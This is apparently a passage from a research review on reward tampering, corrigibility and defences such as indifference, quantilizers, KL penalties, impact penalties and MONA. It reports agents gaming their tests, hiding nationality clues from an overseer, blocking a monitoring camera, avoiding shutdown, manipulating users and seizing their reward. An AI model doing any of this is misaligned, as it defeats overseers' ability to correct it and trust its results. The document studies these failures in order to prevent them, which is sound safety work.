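To work out what the user would have said, the agent needs a causal model of how she responds to events. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can learn this model if her responses follow the same stable patterns in the actual and hypothetical runs. This is an advantage over direct learning, where the designers have to specify how the user's behaviour depends on her goal. But the calculation can require a lot of computing power, and the agent will seldom observe the safe policy in its actual situation.

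Choosing the safe policy is a harder problem, because the agent ignores any correction it would not have received under that policy. Suppose a robot's safe policy is to stay on its charging dock, but it actually starts vacuuming and catches the fringe of a rug, and its owner tells it to keep away from rugs. She would not have thought of rugs if the robot had stayed on the dock, so it concludes that her correction is not part of its goal and ignores it. A more active safe policy would prompt more useful corrections, but it would also give the robot's behaviour more influence over what its owner says. Designers have to find a policy that prompts the corrections they need without manipulating the person who gives them.

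Protecting the answer from the agent's influence also doesn't restrict how the agent finds it. Everitt and colleagues note that any uninfluenceable learner, like the agent that interrogated its user, may speed up its learning in undesirable ways. For example, an agent that wants to know what its owner would have said may read her diary.

Armstrong and colleagues add that designers must settle many details in advance. If the process is "ask a parent", someone has to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. They also say that a process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with the reason for learning online, which was to let people correct mistakes as they appeared.

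### Paying for a change of goal

Another approach lets the actual goal change but removes the agent's reason to cause or prevent the change. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several ways to do this by adjusting the agent's reward. Designers can use these adjustments without fully understanding the original reward function, and in theory the adjustments work however capable the agent is.

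Their example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. At the door, it loses a point if it asks for identification or if staff, who check a random 1% of guests, correct its decision. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving anyone else. Half the guests are adults, and the robot judges age correctly by appearance two-thirds of the time. If it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, it earns about 0.50 points per guest. If it gives them to everyone, it earns 0.99.

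One repair is to use the counterfactual method again and base the reward for a drink on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Always checking would be a terrible policy to follow, with an average score of −1, but it works as a default because it identifies the adults. The default policy therefore doesn't have to be good at the task.

A hypothetical ID check gives the staff no control over the real robot, so Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a version that uses the staff's actual checks. The robot is rewarded or penalized for serving a guest only if staff happened to check that guest's ID, with a positive reward for adults and a negative one for minors. The robot can't affect which guests the staff check and usually can't tell which ones they have checked, so it does best by serving only guests it believes are adults. This version works only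 as long as the robot can't influence whom the staff check.

Their third method deals directly with a switch from one reward function, $R$, to another, $R'$. At the moment of the switch, the agent receives a compensatory reward of

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R'),$$

where $V^*(R)$ is the most it could still have expected under the old function and $V(R')$ is what it expects under the new one. Suppose a factory robot could earn 10 by continuing to make chairs, but its manager may switch it to tables, which would earn it 4. It gets 6 in compensation if she does, so it expects 10 in either case. It would gain nothing by persuading her to make the switch, and would lose reward if it spent any effort on preventing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old function before the switch and for the new one afterwards.

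The compensation has to match the agent's own expectations. If the agent expects 4 from tables but the designers calculate the compensation from a figure of 3, it will get 7 and have reason to bring about the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the agent knows the true model of its world, and say that designers must use the agent's model if it differs. Timing also matters. Carey considers a version that compensates an agent only for what it would expect after reaching a place where its shutdown button works. The agent may still have reason to avoid that place, although in his example a small penalty for the detour was enough to prevent this.

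Indifference also removes the incentive to prepare for a new goal. Suppose the factory robot could order wood for tables, which would reduce the value of its chairs to 9 but raise the value of its tables to 12. If the manager then switched it to tables, its compensation would be 9 − 12 = −3, leaving a total of 9. Without the wood, the total is 10, so the robot doesn't order any. *Human Control* notes that, for the same reason, an indifferent agent need not maintain equipment it would use only during shutdown. It also need not ensure that it receives the right instructions, or avoid building other agents that resist correction.

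*Human Control* describes an improved version, causal indifference, in which the agent plans as if something outside its control determined the instruction. If the robot gives equal weight to chairs and tables, ordering the wood is worth (9 + 12)/2 = 10.5 and not ordering it is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7, so it orders the wood. The robot also has reason to avoid building agents that would resist the instruction. But it still has no incentive to keep its manager properly informed, because it plans as if her instruction didn't depend on what it tells her.

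An indifferent agent may not protect its own indifference either. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent that deleted the compensation would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal to make the arrangement more stable. Hudson's transformation also first makes an agent indifferent to updates, then uses its small bonus to make the agent prefer accepting them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with an incentive to protect the reward function that contains its shutdown behaviour, and to pass that behaviour on to any successors. Its argument that the agent will leave the shutdown button alone is less certain, because it relies on further design measures and assumes that the agent's normal reward function contains no explicit incentive to manipulate the button.

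### A hidden goal or the present one

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two general ways to keep an agent from gaining by changing its goal. One is to score future outcomes with the current reward function. The other is to use a latent variable, a quantity the agent must infer and cannot influence, such as the user's true goal or what she would have said under a safe policy.

The two approaches lead to different behaviour when an agent expects to learn more about its goal. Suppose a household robot is shopping for tomorrow's dinner, and its owner will find out tonight whether her guests eat meat. Its current reward function favours a roast. An agent that uses this function and ignores future changes buys the meat, then has to shop again if she corrects the function. An agent that treats her goal as unknown can wait for the answer or buy food that suits either case. Everitt and colleagues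 suggest that planning for several possible goals may also make an agent more careful about side effects.

The advantage reverses if the designers made a mistake in the learning process. The agent that uses its current reward function accepts a new one even if nobody anticipated the change. The agent with a hidden goal may dismiss the same correction as uninformative, or as something its owner would not have said under the safe policy. Latent variables are also harder to specify and take more computation.

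Designers can keep both advantages by making the agent ignore future changes to its learning process, as Everitt and colleagues suggest. The robot can then prepare for what its owner may tell it tonight, and she can still correct the learning process itself. For example, she could replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, which would turn the robot into the simpler kind of agent. But the robot would have no more reason to stop a hacker from changing the process than to stop her.

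None of these designs prevents an agent from changing the person herself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls people's preferences "uninfluenceable" if, whatever the agent does, they develop as they would if it did nothing. That condition is much harder to meet than one about a learning rule. The paper also notes that an agent can have reason to influence a person's preferences even when it optimises a single fixed reward function. For example, a fitness assistant might optimise only for its user's present wish to run every morning. Because she has to do the running, the assistant has reason to keep her from losing interest, even if she would otherwise have been happy to take up something else.

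## Can constraints make an imperfect goal safe to pursue?

The designs discussed so far try to give an agent a good goal, or to remove its reasons for changing the goal it has. Designers can also assume that the goal is flawed and limit how the agent pursues it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, includes two such limits among its eight research topics: a penalty for side effects, and "mild optimization", where a system stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well instead of searching for the best possible score.

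A general limit on an agent's behavior might stop forms of tampering that nobody has foreseen. But an agent can obey many such limits and still change its own reward, so designers need to check whether each limit prevents this.

### Sampling from the best one per cent

Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed an agent that is a compromise between imitating people and maximising utility. It needs a reference policy, a trusted pattern of behaviour such as the range of things a person might do in the same situation. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. If the reference policy takes action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability

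$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

The actions in the top fraction have a combined probability of $q$ under the reference policy. The agent divides each of their probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to 1, and it never takes the other actions.

Suppose the reference policy tampers one time in a million, and the agent samples from the best 1% of that policy's actions. The agent then tampers with a probability of at most $0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001$, or one time in ten thousand, no matter how much reward it would get by tampering. A maximiser would tamper every time if tampering brought the most reward.

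An agent can roughly imitate a quantilizer by drawing 100 actions from the reference policy and taking the highest-scoring one. The chance that at least one of the 100 is an act of tampering is at most one in ten thousand, the same bound as before. Training a single system to behave this way on its own is harder, and a reply under a post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem.

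The same argument limits other harms. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor showed that sampling from the best 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the reference policy, and sampling from the best 1% at most 100 times as much. MIRI adds that an agent designed to seek only a good enough result might achieve it by building a maximiser. A quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely would.

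Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the explicit reward $U$ and a hidden part $I$ that the designers left out. Suppose that $I$ is never positive, and that the demonstrations lose no more than $k$ on average because of it. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}[U(a)] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

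Tampering fits this case because it makes the observed reward higher than the intended one. If $k$ is 0.002, sampling from the best 10% loses at most 0.02 through the hidden part, and sampling from the best 1% loses at most 0.2. Moving from the best 10% to the best 1% therefore improves the guarantee only if it raises the explicit reward by more than 0.18.

Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the designers know only this much about $I$. If $I$ can take any positive or negative value, imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee.

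Carey tested quantilizers on three games with a misleading reward. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward but received reward for leaning forward, and in another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The reinforcement learners gamed all three rewards, and the quantilizers did better than them on the true objective. Only one quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation, the one that sampled from the best 1% in the hopping task. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, which was the only one of the three where the theory gave a guarantee. The theory assumes access to the reference policy itself, whereas these quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of human games.

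### Where the bound fails

The quantilizer's bound applies only to a single choice. Suppose tampering takes three steps, and the reference policy takes each step 1% of the time, so it completes all three once in a million runs. A 1% quantilizer that chooses between whole plans can make this at most 100 times as likely, or once in ten thousand runs. If it chooses again at every step, it can make each step 100 times as likely, so that all three are certain. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

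Designers also need to know how often the reference policy tampers. If they see no tampering in 3,000 demonstrations, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in a thousand. Sampling from the best 1% could raise that rate to one in ten.

In their work on corrupt rewards, Everitt and colleagues studied a version that doesn't need human demonstrations. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward above some threshold, and stays there. They assume that at most $c$ of the $|\mathcal{S}|$ states are corrupt and that high rewards are common. With the best threshold, the agent's average loss per step, out of a maximum reward of 1, is at most

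$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{c/|\mathcal{S}|}\right)^2.$$

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 31 states pass it, so the agent has about a 3% chance of settling in the corrupt one. Its loss is at most 0.06, while the two idealised agents that tried to find the best state could lose almost everything. If a quarter of the states are corrupt, the upper bound on the agent's loss rises to 0.75.

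Adding randomness in other ways doesn't give the same protection. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that sometimes acts at random will nearly always end up there. The quantilizer chooses between states, so it counts the corrupt state only once, however many actions lead to it. But it has to visit every state before it chooses, including any in which it has taken over its reward, and the proof assumes it can always leave.

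### The penalty used in training language models

Engineers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually set a softer limit. They penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which is normally the model as it was before this training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

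$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $U$ is the observed reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the new policy more often takes actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

If the reference policy tampers once in a million times, a policy that always tampers has a divergence from it of $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 = 13.8$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 1.38, so always tampering scores higher than honest work if it brings more than 1.38 in extra reward. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds of tampering rather than working honestly by $e^{\Delta U/\beta}$, where $\Delta U$ is the extra reward from tampering. An extra reward of 1 raises the odds from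 one in a million to about one in 45, and an extra reward of 2 raises them to about 485 to 1 in favour.

Unlike the quantilizer's limit, this limit weakens as tampering becomes more profitable. A 1% quantilizer has a divergence of at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ and tampers at most 0.01% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could tamper 38% of the time if nearly all of its divergence came from tampering.

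Kwa and colleagues found a more serious failure when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They proved that some policies can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference policy. If the true utility isn't also heavy-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the reference policy.

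Suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference policy. A new policy can raise the average reward by at least 10 by getting a reward above $t$ with probability $10/t$. Its divergence from the reference policy is about 0.08 for $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.00015 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the reference probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would stay near 10, because the reference policy would almost never produce such rewards.

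Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two of them on 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring inputs, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, a small gain for a divergence of 13.35. They warn that future rewards may be different, and that their theorem shows such policies exist, not that training will find them.

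Tampering is an obvious source of heavy tails. A reward model's scores fall in a limited range, but an agent that can write to the memory where its reward is stored can enter any number. If the reference policy does this once in a million times and enters a billion, an agent that does it once in 100,000 times gains 9,000 in average reward at a divergence of 0.00001. Designers can prevent this by capping the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 for the whole run and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty holds the odds of tampering to about one in 45 if the reference policy's rate is in fact one in a million.

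### When the reference policy is learned

The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people would write or do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such a model without staying close to people. Suppose people never tamper, but the model gives tampering a probability of 1%. By the usual measure of prediction error, the model is only 0.01 away from the people. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes tampers, which they never do.

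A careful predictor has to leave some probability for behaviour it hasn't seen. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about its data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another under which they behave the same way until some new event occurs, then pursue maximum reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish between the two. The second hypothesis needs a slightly longer program, so the predictor gives it less weight but can't rule it out.

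If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second hypothesis keeps about one millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can then wait for the new event and maximise reward from that point on, with a total divergence of about 13.9 no matter how long it continues. The extra instructions are short when the event is easy to describe and the goal is simple, and "maximise the sum of rewards" is very simple. The penalty may therefore not stop an agent from seizing control of its reward if that is the surest way to a high reward, even if everyone in the training data would refuse to do so.

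More data hardly helps. It makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and another model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent was limited to a total divergence from it of either 10 or 20 over each 256-token episode.

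With an allowance of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. Mixtral then generated empty replies from the student, and each counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With an allowance of 10, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the larger-allowance agent 89% of the time, and to that of the smaller-allowance agent 85% of the time.

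A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would stay this silent in even that share of real conversations. Longer episodes spread the same divergence allowance over more words but didn't reduce the silences, so engineers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per word. The experiment shows reward gaming by a fairly weak agent. It supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour its reference policy doesn't rule out, but it doesn't test whether a capable agent would seize its reward this way.

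Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what the trusted person would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. Suppose three hypotheses assign cleaning the floor probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and tampering 0, 0.02 and 0.1. The reference policy then gives cleaning 0.7 and tampering 0. It asks for help with the remaining probability.

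If the true hypothesis is in the set, any policy within a given divergence of this reference policy is also within that divergence of the person's policy, so the agent cannot take an action the person would never take. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the reference policy for a large model. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and it could not use methods that differ too much from anything a person might do.

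### Penalties for changing the world

Impact penalties compare the results of an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They need no record of trusted behaviour. Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how much harder an action makes it to reach other states of the world:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\, 0\big).$$

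Here $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The reach from one state to another is 1 if the agent is already there, and is multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step the agent needs to get there. The agent gets a large penalty for breaking a vase because it can never return to a state with an intact vase.

Stepping on a setting tile in the rocks-and-diamonds grid barely changes what the agent can reach, because it can restore the setting in at most three extra steps by stepping off the tile and on again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, states with the old setting become less than 3% harder to reach. They make up half of all states, so the penalty is below 0.015. In the earlier example, flipping the diamond setting and collecting everything raised the observed reward from 1 to 3 per step. The designers would have to multiply the penalty by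 more than 130 to cancel one step of that gain. A penalty that strong might also stop the agent from pushing a diamond into a corner, because the diamond would then be stuck permanently.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency* (2020), uses a set of auxiliary goals. These can be random, and the designers don't have to care about them. Apart from scaling, the penalty for action $a$ is

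$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal $i$ after the action, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The absolute value means that gains in ability count as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost any goal for longer, so it pays a penalty. Relative reachability counts only losses and would miss this.

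Penalizing an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals should discourage the sort of takeover that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe, because seizing energy and disabling people would greatly change what the agent could achieve. But if the agent only overwrites the number in memory that records its reward, and none of the auxiliary goals depends on that number, it can pursue them exactly as well as before and the penalty is zero. Impact penalties therefore work best against large-scale tampering, and may miss small acts that leave the rest of the world unchanged.

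### Planning only one step ahead

Many forms of tampering need preparation that brings no reward until later. Uesato and colleagues' myopic approval agents therefore tampered much less than standard ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow. MONA gives it credit only for its own reward and for an overseer's approval $A$:

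$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A(s_t,a_t).$$

The overseer judges in advance whether the action seems a good step towards the goal. The agent can therefore still learn long tasks, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In another, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used its summary to decide on the loan. The reward favoured decisions biased by nationality, and with ordinary training the model learned to hide clues to the applicant's nationality in the summary. MONA largely prevented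 both strategies, because the first step no longer got credit for reward from the second step.

The third environment tests tampering with a sensor. In a small grid, an agent receives reward for pushing boxes into a hole, but its designers want only one box to go in. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box entering. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push several others into the hole. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

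Suppose blocking the camera lets the agent push in three boxes instead of one. Ordinary training credits the first step of that plan with a later reward of 3, compared with 1 for leaving the camera unblocked. Under MONA, that step earns nothing by itself. If the overseer gives it an approval of 0, and gives 0.5 for pushing a box towards the hole, the agent learns to push the box towards the hole instead. She can withhold approval because she sees no good reason for the first step, even if she doesn't recognise it as tampering.

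MONA gives no protection when one action is enough to tamper, as in Africa and Ting's model of a system that grades itself. This matters more for an agent that can write and run a program as a single action, because the program can carry out a long plan. The overseer must also give her approval before she sees the results. If she approves whatever has led to high reward in the past, the agent again gets credit for steps that lead to tampering later. And the agent can't learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to her, so MONA rules out some of the surprising solutions that designers use reinforcement learning to find.

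*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training method that allows long-term planning but stops the agent from gaining reward through routes the designers choose. The designers pick out a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's opinions, and train the agent as if that part developed as it would under some default behaviour, whatever the agent actually did. In the earlier news app example, training would score clips by the user's original taste, so the app would gain nothing by changing it.

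The agent may still change her taste by accident, because the objective gives it no reason not to. The designers also need a causal model good enough to separate the two routes, and need to know which parts of the world are delicate. If they leave out the camera, for example, the agent can still gain by blocking it.

### Goals that an agent can satisfy

Another option is to limit how much reward an agent can get. Tampering gains an agent nothing if it can already earn the maximum honestly, so a modest goal might seem safe. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with agents whose reward worked somewhat like hunger.

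The agents played two small grid games. In DoorKey, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides a reward for finishing, they had three "needs", for exploring, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need $h_k$ started at 0.5, grew over time and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The extra reward at each step was the fall in the total drive $D = \sum_k h_k^2$. Over an episode these falls add up to

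$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \leq 0.75,$$

so no behaviour could earn more than 0.75 by relieving needs. Some agents also had a tampering action that set all three needs to zero.

Agents with that action solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In the other game, KeyCorridor, agents with the action solved none of 20 runs, and agents without it solved all 20.

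Agents could earn more reward by finishing the task than by giving up on it. In 200 layouts of DoorKey, Metoyer found solutions worth at least 1.46 each, while an episode that left the task unsolved could earn at most 0.75. The best plan was to tamper once or twice and also finish the task. The trained agents earned only about 0.7. They relieved their needs throughout the episode but otherwise acted almost at random.

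The failure therefore came from learning, not from the agent's incentives. Metoyer suggests an explanation but does not test it. An agent that acts at random uses the tampering action about once in seven steps, which is enough to collect nearly all the satisfaction available. The frequent small rewards for relieving needs may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Charging the agent for each use of the tampering action solved the problem in one version of DoorKey:

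| Reward | Cost per use | Runs solved | Share of steps spent tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and needs, with tampering action | 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| Task and needs, with tampering action | 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| Task and needs, with tampering action | 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| Task and needs, with tampering action | 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| Task and needs, without tampering action | – | 20 of 20 | – |
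| Task only | – | 11 of 20 | – |

The needs helped the agent learn as long as it couldn't satisfy them directly. Once it could, it did worse with them than with no extra reward. The penalty worked because the environment detected every use of the action. A penalty is less reliable if the detector can miss some tampering, because an agent may learn to evade detection, as one did in REALab.

These results come from one learning algorithm and two simple games, in which the agent could tamper at any time by taking one action. But they expose a gap in analysing incentives with causal influence diagrams. Such an analysis describes what an ideal optimiser would do, but a real learner may settle for tampering even when it would earn more by doing the task.

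### Predictors without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building powerful systems that do not pursue goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would include explicit estimates of uncertainty. The system would be designed to assign accurate probabilities, without choosing answers for their effects.

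If designers train a prediction system on a fixed set of data, it can't improve its score by changing the world, because the correct answers are already in the data. This protection is weaker if the system's predictions are public and the designers later train it on what happened. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may come true because it causes customers to withdraw their money. A system rewarded for accuracy could then improve its score by making self-fulfilling predictions. Designers can instead ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but they can rarely observe that outcome to check the prediction.

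The proposal gives up autonomous action. A predictor can estimate whether a drug will work, but someone has to decide to make it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that the predictor could also check the actions of ordinary agents, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the probability was too high. A strict threshold would block many harmless actions in unfamiliar situations, where the predictor is unsure, but a loose one would let some tampering through.

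A user could also turn the predictor back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably lead to the highest recorded reward and having a program carry out the answer. If changing the record is the most probable way to get that reward, an accurate predictor will output that action.

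## Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

Most of the arguments so far assume that an agent tries to maximise its reward, or whatever its designers have substituted for it. AIXI does this by definition, as does a planner whose code scores every plan. It is less obvious that a neural network trained with reinforcement learning does. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, but the trained network may aim at something else. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it usually will.

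### Reward as reinforcement

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Later writers call such a system a reward-seeker. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

His argument starts from what reward does during training. In a basic policy-gradient method, the network's parameters $\theta$ change after each action by

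$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and the reward $r_t$ sets how far the parameters move in that direction. Nothing in the formula requires the network to know that reward exists.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to each press, which were about rubbish, bins and grasping. Once the robot is capable enough to understand the button, it works out that pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press it and turn it into a robot that no longer clears rubbish. Because it cares about rubbish, it leaves the button alone. Turner expects most goals to give an agent a similar reason to avoid the button. He allows that agents may come to care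 about reward to some extent, as some people do, but not as their main goal.

The realistic agent in the chess example reasoned the same way when it declined to rewrite its utility function. Turner also claims that training tends to produce a goal about rubbish rather than about reward.

Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner, but the proofs apply only if the algorithm tries every action in every state. Suppose clearing rubbish earns 1 per step and pressing a distant button would earn 100 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rubbish is worth 10 in total and the button 1000. Even if the button takes 40 unrewarded steps to reach, the trip is worth $0.9^{40} \times 1000 = 14.8$, so an agent that has converged sets out for it. Turner points out that a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, and a robot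 that never presses the button never receives the reward that would reinforce pressing it. To prevent an early accidental press, he would keep the button away from the robot until it can predict what pressing it would do.

He concedes that AIXI would take control of its reward, and kill people in doing so, unless its reward were something like a constant. But he knows of no reason to think that real training gets closer to AIXI as it improves. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which leaves out many agents that plan.

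### Goals that generalise wrongly

Experiments confirm that an agent trained with a reward can pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

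They call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, the agent keeps its abilities but earns little reward because it appears to optimise something other than the intended objective. To make "appears to" precise, they define $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ as the probability of its behaviour $\tau$ under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ as the probability under a mixture of policies that pursue nothing. The goal has misgeneralised if the reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

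In another of their games, an agent received reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though collecting the extra keys only delayed its reward. It had learned to pursue keys, which had been a means to reward in training.

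These were small networks that saw only the pixels of a game and had no way to tamper with their reward signal. They show that reward doesn't have to become the goal, but we can't infer from them what a system that understands its own training would pursue.

Randomly placing the coin in only 2% of CoinRun's training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. Varied training weakens goals that stop predicting reward. In CoinRun, this left the goal of getting the coin, which the designers wanted. But if the reward sometimes departs from the task, the same process could weaken the intended goal.

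### Selection for the score

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in the comments under Turner's essay. He says that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour choosing actions that way. For example, if the tests for 2% of programming problems contain mistakes, a model that always writes correct programs passes at most 98% of the time, while a model that aims to pass the tests can reach 100%.

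Turner replies that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded goal is the only red object, training favours an agent that seeks red objects just as much as one that seeks reward. He also notes that evolution selected people for the number of their descendants without making that their main aim. Christiano finds the analogy with people weak, because many things in the human brain, not only a search for high-reward behaviour, may shape what people want.

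Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, finds Turner's reply plausible if reward matches the task everywhere except where the agent seizes control of the reward, since the agent may never explore that exception. He finds it less plausible when small mismatches keep appearing, as they do if an agent can nearly always raise a human rating slightly by thinking about the rater. Most of the reward models described earlier have mismatches of this kind.

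The dispute then shifts to exploration. Wei Dai imagines an agent that receives its reward as an input, notices this, and considers whether to try to increase it. If it decides not to, a small change to its network that reversed the decision would raise its expected reward, so training pushes towards that change. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replies that training wouldn't do this if the agent never acted on the idea, because there would be no resulting reward to reinforce it.

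Pope's answer is strong for a button that the robot never touches, but weaker for an idea that occurs once in ten thousand attempts, because training may include millions of attempts. Language models also learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner wrote in his essay that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, although he still expects ordinary training not to produce it.

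A capable agent might protect its first goal by avoiding experiences that would change it. Daniel Filan, in the comments, doubts that this would last, because a complicated training environment also rewards trying new things. Researchers also usually treat a method as defective if it leaves much of the available reward uncollected, and they improve its exploration, memory or planning. The next version of the method may therefore no longer produce agents that avoid the most rewarding behaviour, unless the researchers recognise that behaviour as tampering.

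### Agents that plan

The clearest exceptions to Turner's claim are agents that search through predicted outcomes. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, tries out moves in a model of the game and uses a neural network to estimate who will win from each position. With more search, mistakes in those estimates matter less, and its choices approach the ones most likely to win. When Go programs with this kind of search are ahead, they give up territory to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. Critics see this as straightforward optimisation of reward. Turner replies that the search optimises a learned estimate, which may track something that accompanied reward in the past.

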